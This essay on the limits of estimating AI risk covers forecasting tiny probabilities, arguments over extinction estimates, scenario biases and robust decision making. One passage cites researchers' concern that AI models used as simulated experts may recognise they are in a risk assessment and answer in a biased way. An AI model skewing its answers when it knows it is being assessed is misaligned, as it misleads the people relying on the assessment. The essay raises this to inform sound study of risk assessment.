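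According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which runs a project to forecast mass killings, Friedman noted that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. But "rare" in a tournament means something like a 2% chance. If all 380 questions had been about independent events with a 1 in 1,000 chance, there would have been a 68% chance that none happened. For events with a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would have been 96%. Even with this enormous data set, it would hardly have been possible to tell whether a forecaster who said 1 in 1,000 was more accurate than one who said 1 in 10,000, and regulators often set thresholds in that range.

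### The case against extinction estimates

The best-known argument for ignoring some of these numbers is in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They point out that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a record of accurate forecasts. Astronomers estimating the risk of an asteroid impact have thousands of small impacts and well-understood physics to draw on, but there are no comparable cases and no theory for human extinction caused by AI.

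A good forecasting record does not show that someone's estimates of very small risks are reliable either. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. He would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet it could take many forecasts to detect the error from his record.

Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be his 1% floor. Only a fraction $\epsilon$ of his forecasts are wrong, and on the logarithmic scoring rule his average score is worse by roughly $\epsilon^2$. The scores also vary by chance, with a variance of about 0.1. To detect the difference over $N$ forecasts, the chance variation in the average has to be much smaller than the difference:

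$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{N}} \ll \epsilon^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \sim \frac{1}{\epsilon^4} = 100{,}000{,}000$$

With the squared-error score that Friedman and colleagues used, it would take about a trillion. The opposite mistake is easier to detect, because the logarithmic rule gives an unlimited penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens. Unsure forecasters therefore have a reason to report the high end of their range.

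Estimates differ as widely as we would expect from this argument. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the middle half of the experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor add a political argument. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine, and a probability alone does not provide one. They do not object to forecasts of economic effects or test scores, or to companies using extinction forecasts privately. Their argument therefore does not count against numerical estimates of ransomware losses.

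#### Replies

The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, in which a probability is a degree of belief that anyone can have about anything. This criticism misses their point, because they largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object only that nobody has justified these estimates well enough to base public policy on them.

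A reader of the essay made a better objection, that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of this. They anticipate this objection by arguing that people who want to restrict freedom must carry the burden of proof, but that is a principle about who has to provide evidence and does not show that the risk is low.

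Another reader pointed out that when forecasters give a probability of extinction, it is unclear how much they expect people to do to prevent it. An astronomer can calculate the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI developers create the danger and work on controlling it at the same time, so a forecaster who gives a "5% risk" might be assuming a great deal of safety work or very little. Forecasters could fix this by stating their assumptions.

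The argument against uncertain numbers also applies to verbal ratings. Someone who rates the risk of losing control of AI as "low" has no more past cases, theory or proven skill to rely on than someone who writes "1%". The argument is a reason to prefer a verbal rating only if the rating describes something people can observe, such as how many safeguards have passed a test.

SaferAI appears to accept that its numerical method has limits for loss of control. A member of its team has said that its work on this risk takes a very different, more qualitative approach.

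### False precision and simulated experts

Barbara Mellers, one of Friedman's co-authors, accepts that false precision can be a real concern. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) looked for the problem in survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering more information. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the poorer forecasters. So false precision may be a greater problem among people who produce the numbers than among those who read them.

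One remedy is to publish the whole range. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He warned that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and preferred a chart of how likely different levels of risk were. Such a chart represents the uncertainty better than a single figure, but a regulator who cares about expected harm still has to decide how much weight to give the tail.

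Simulated experts pose another problem, which Jackson and colleagues call "epistemic circularity". As AI models become more capable, they may recognize that they are taking part in a risk assessment and give biased answers. Jackson and colleagues also cite research in which language models' estimates varied from one model to another and favoured well-documented subjects, whereas unprecedented harms are poorly documented.

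They recommend combining simulated experts with human ones, under human oversight, rather than banning simulated experts, because suitable humans are scarce and often disagree. An assessor could also include questions with known answers and build panels from several developers' models, although models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Replacing numbers with verbal ratings would not help, because a language model that is biased about a probability would be just as biased about whether to call a risk "low".

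### Where scenarios mislead

A detailed scenario is easier to imagine than a vague one but less likely to happen, because every detail is another thing that has to be true. If a scenario has ten details and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about a 35% chance of being right. People often think the more detailed scenario is more likely, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

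In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and typically answered 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations, and typically answered 0.47%. Both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but the invasion gave people a reason to believe that a suspension would happen.

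Listing the ways something can happen also makes it seem more likely. Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. This "unpacking" effect can improve accuracy, as it did here, because more than nine in ten American deaths have natural causes.

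More worryingly, readers may underestimate the risks that a list omits. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, with several major branches removed for some participants. To account for the missing branches, those participants should have put "all other problems" at about 47% instead of about 8%, but they put it at 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

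An assessor with three vivid election scenarios is therefore likely to overrate each of them and underrate everything else. Writing "likely" instead of a number would not prevent this, because the error is in the judgement, and it would make the error harder to find. The difference between 0.47 and 0.14 is obvious, but two groups would have seemed to agree if both had written "very unlikely".

Several precautions take little effort. Assessors can rate the broad harm before they read any scenarios, then make sure that no scenario it includes gets a higher rating. They can add an entry for "any other way the harm could happen", with its own rating. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made the conjunction error less often when asked how many cases out of 100 would fit each description.

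#### Ratings that nobody can add up

Suppose an assessor finds ten scenarios for the same harm and rates each one "low". If "low" means a chance below 5%, the chance that at least one of them happens could be as high as 40% if they are independent, and 50% if no two can happen together. If the assessor hasn't said what "low" means, nobody can calculate the combined chance. Assessors can avoid this problem by defining the limits of each rating where possible, and by rating the combined risk separately where it isn't.

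Verbal ratings are also hard to prove wrong, since a risk rated "low" can still materialize. A single disaster would not refute a 1% estimate either. But if ten disasters followed a hundred independent estimates of 1%, the estimates were probably too low.

#### Convenient scenarios

A more serious weakness is that the assessor chooses the scenarios. In the election example, there are 2,925 ways to choose three scenarios from the 27 combinations of attacker, method and target. A developer could pick three in which its safeguards work well. Numerical models have the same weakness. SaferAI's totals, for example, also depend on which attacks the modellers selected.

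A regulator could reduce this freedom by drawing some of the scenarios at random after the developer has settled on its safeguards. If nine of the 27 combinations would expose a weakness, three random draws would miss all nine 28% of the time, and six draws would miss them 6% of the time. Random draws can only test scenarios on the list, so the regulator would also want outsiders to propose new ones.

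### Bounds instead of estimates

An assessor does not always have to choose between a full estimate and a word. A scenario can never be more likely than its least likely necessary step, however the steps influence one another:

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \text{ and} \dots \text{and } A_n) \le \min_i P(A_i)$$

Suppose a persuasion campaign can change the result of a national election only if the race is extremely close, and one race in 25 is that close. Then the chance that the campaign changes the winner of a randomly chosen election is at most 4%. The assessor can calculate this limit without figures for fake accounts, voters' replies or any correlations.

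A 4% bound would satisfy a regulator with a 5% limit, but be useless to one with a limit of 1 in 10,000. It also covers only one scenario. A bound is safest when it depends on something the attacker cannot choose, and attackers can choose which election to target. If they wait for a close race, their chance of success could exceed 4%. Fixed probabilities misled the analysts of bioterrorism in a similar way.

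### Agreement between models

Another option is to build several risk models and rely only on the results they share. Jackson and colleagues suggest that finding the same safeguard to be best across models may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of any one model's total risk estimate.

Some agreement happens by chance. If three models ranked four safeguards at random, all three would put the same one first 1 time in 16. They would produce the same complete order only 1 time in 576, so a full match between independent models is much stronger evidence than a shared first choice.

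A useful second model could be very simple. One critic of SaferAI's approach argued for asking cybersecurity experts to estimate the total damage directly instead, because they would allow for things the step-by-step model leaves out, such as attackers rushing into a profitable crime. SaferAI's team answered that experts who consider only the total may be imagining different attacks, and that estimating each step shows where the risk comes from. The team would like to compare the two methods, but estimating one scenario with human experts took eight weeks and cost $10,000. If the methods gave different results, researchers would at least learn that one of them was leaving out something important.

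### Decisions that work across many futures

Analysts at RAND developed robust decision making, which doesn't require estimating which future is most likely. The analyst tests each possible decision in many futures, often thousands of them on a computer, and looks for a decision that does acceptably in most. The analyst then studies the futures in which that decision fails and tries to improve it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites work of this kind, including a British study of state support for nuclear programmes.

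This example compares three decisions across three possible futures. The costs are invented, in millions of dollars, and include damage, safeguards and lost business. The number in brackets is the "regret", which is how much more a decision costs than the best decision for that future.

| Decision | AI helps attackers a little | AI helps them moderately | AI helps them a lot | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
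| Release to everyone | 10 (0) | 100 (30) | 1,000 (800) | 800 |
| Release with identity checks | 40 (30) | 70 (0) | 300 (100) | 100 |
| Delay for a year | 200 (190) | 200 (130) | 200 (0) | 190 |

Identity checks have the smallest worst-case regret. The developer can reach this result without giving any future a probability.

The same table shows how precise a probability would have to be. If we leave out the middle future and let $p$ be the chance that AI helps attackers a lot, checks cost $40 + 260p$ on average, compared with $10 + 990p$ for a full release and 200 for a delay. Checks have the lowest average cost when $p$ is between about 4% and 62%, so even an estimate with error bars from 5% to 60% would be precise enough to choose them.

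Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Identity checks fail the second condition in this example, because they cost $30 million more than a full release if AI helps attackers only a little. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways also wanted policies to be helpful if the risk is high, and that requirement rules out the full release. No decision in the table is best in both cases, so the developer has to accept some regret.

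The method can let one extreme future decide the result, however improbable that future is. Suppose we add a future in which either kind of release leads to a $1 trillion catastrophe that a delay would have prevented. Delay then has by far the smallest worst-case regret. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize calculations of expected harm for a similar reason, comparing them to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide what a person believes.

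Someone therefore has to judge which futures are likely enough to include. If the only two possible outcomes are the catastrophe and AI helping attackers a little, a delay costs less on average than identity checks when the chance of catastrophe is above about 1 in 6,000. A scenario could show how the catastrophe might happen, but not whether its chance is above that threshold.

This judgement matters less if the decision can be changed later. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public institutions cannot rely on a single forecast of progress up to 2030, and recommends controls that depend on conditions and are revised regularly. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also argues that regulators should be able to act early, expand their measures quickly and respond as conditions change. A developer that releases a model with identity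 checks can tighten them or withdraw access when new evidence appears, but an early misjudgement of the risk is much harder to correct if anyone can download the model.
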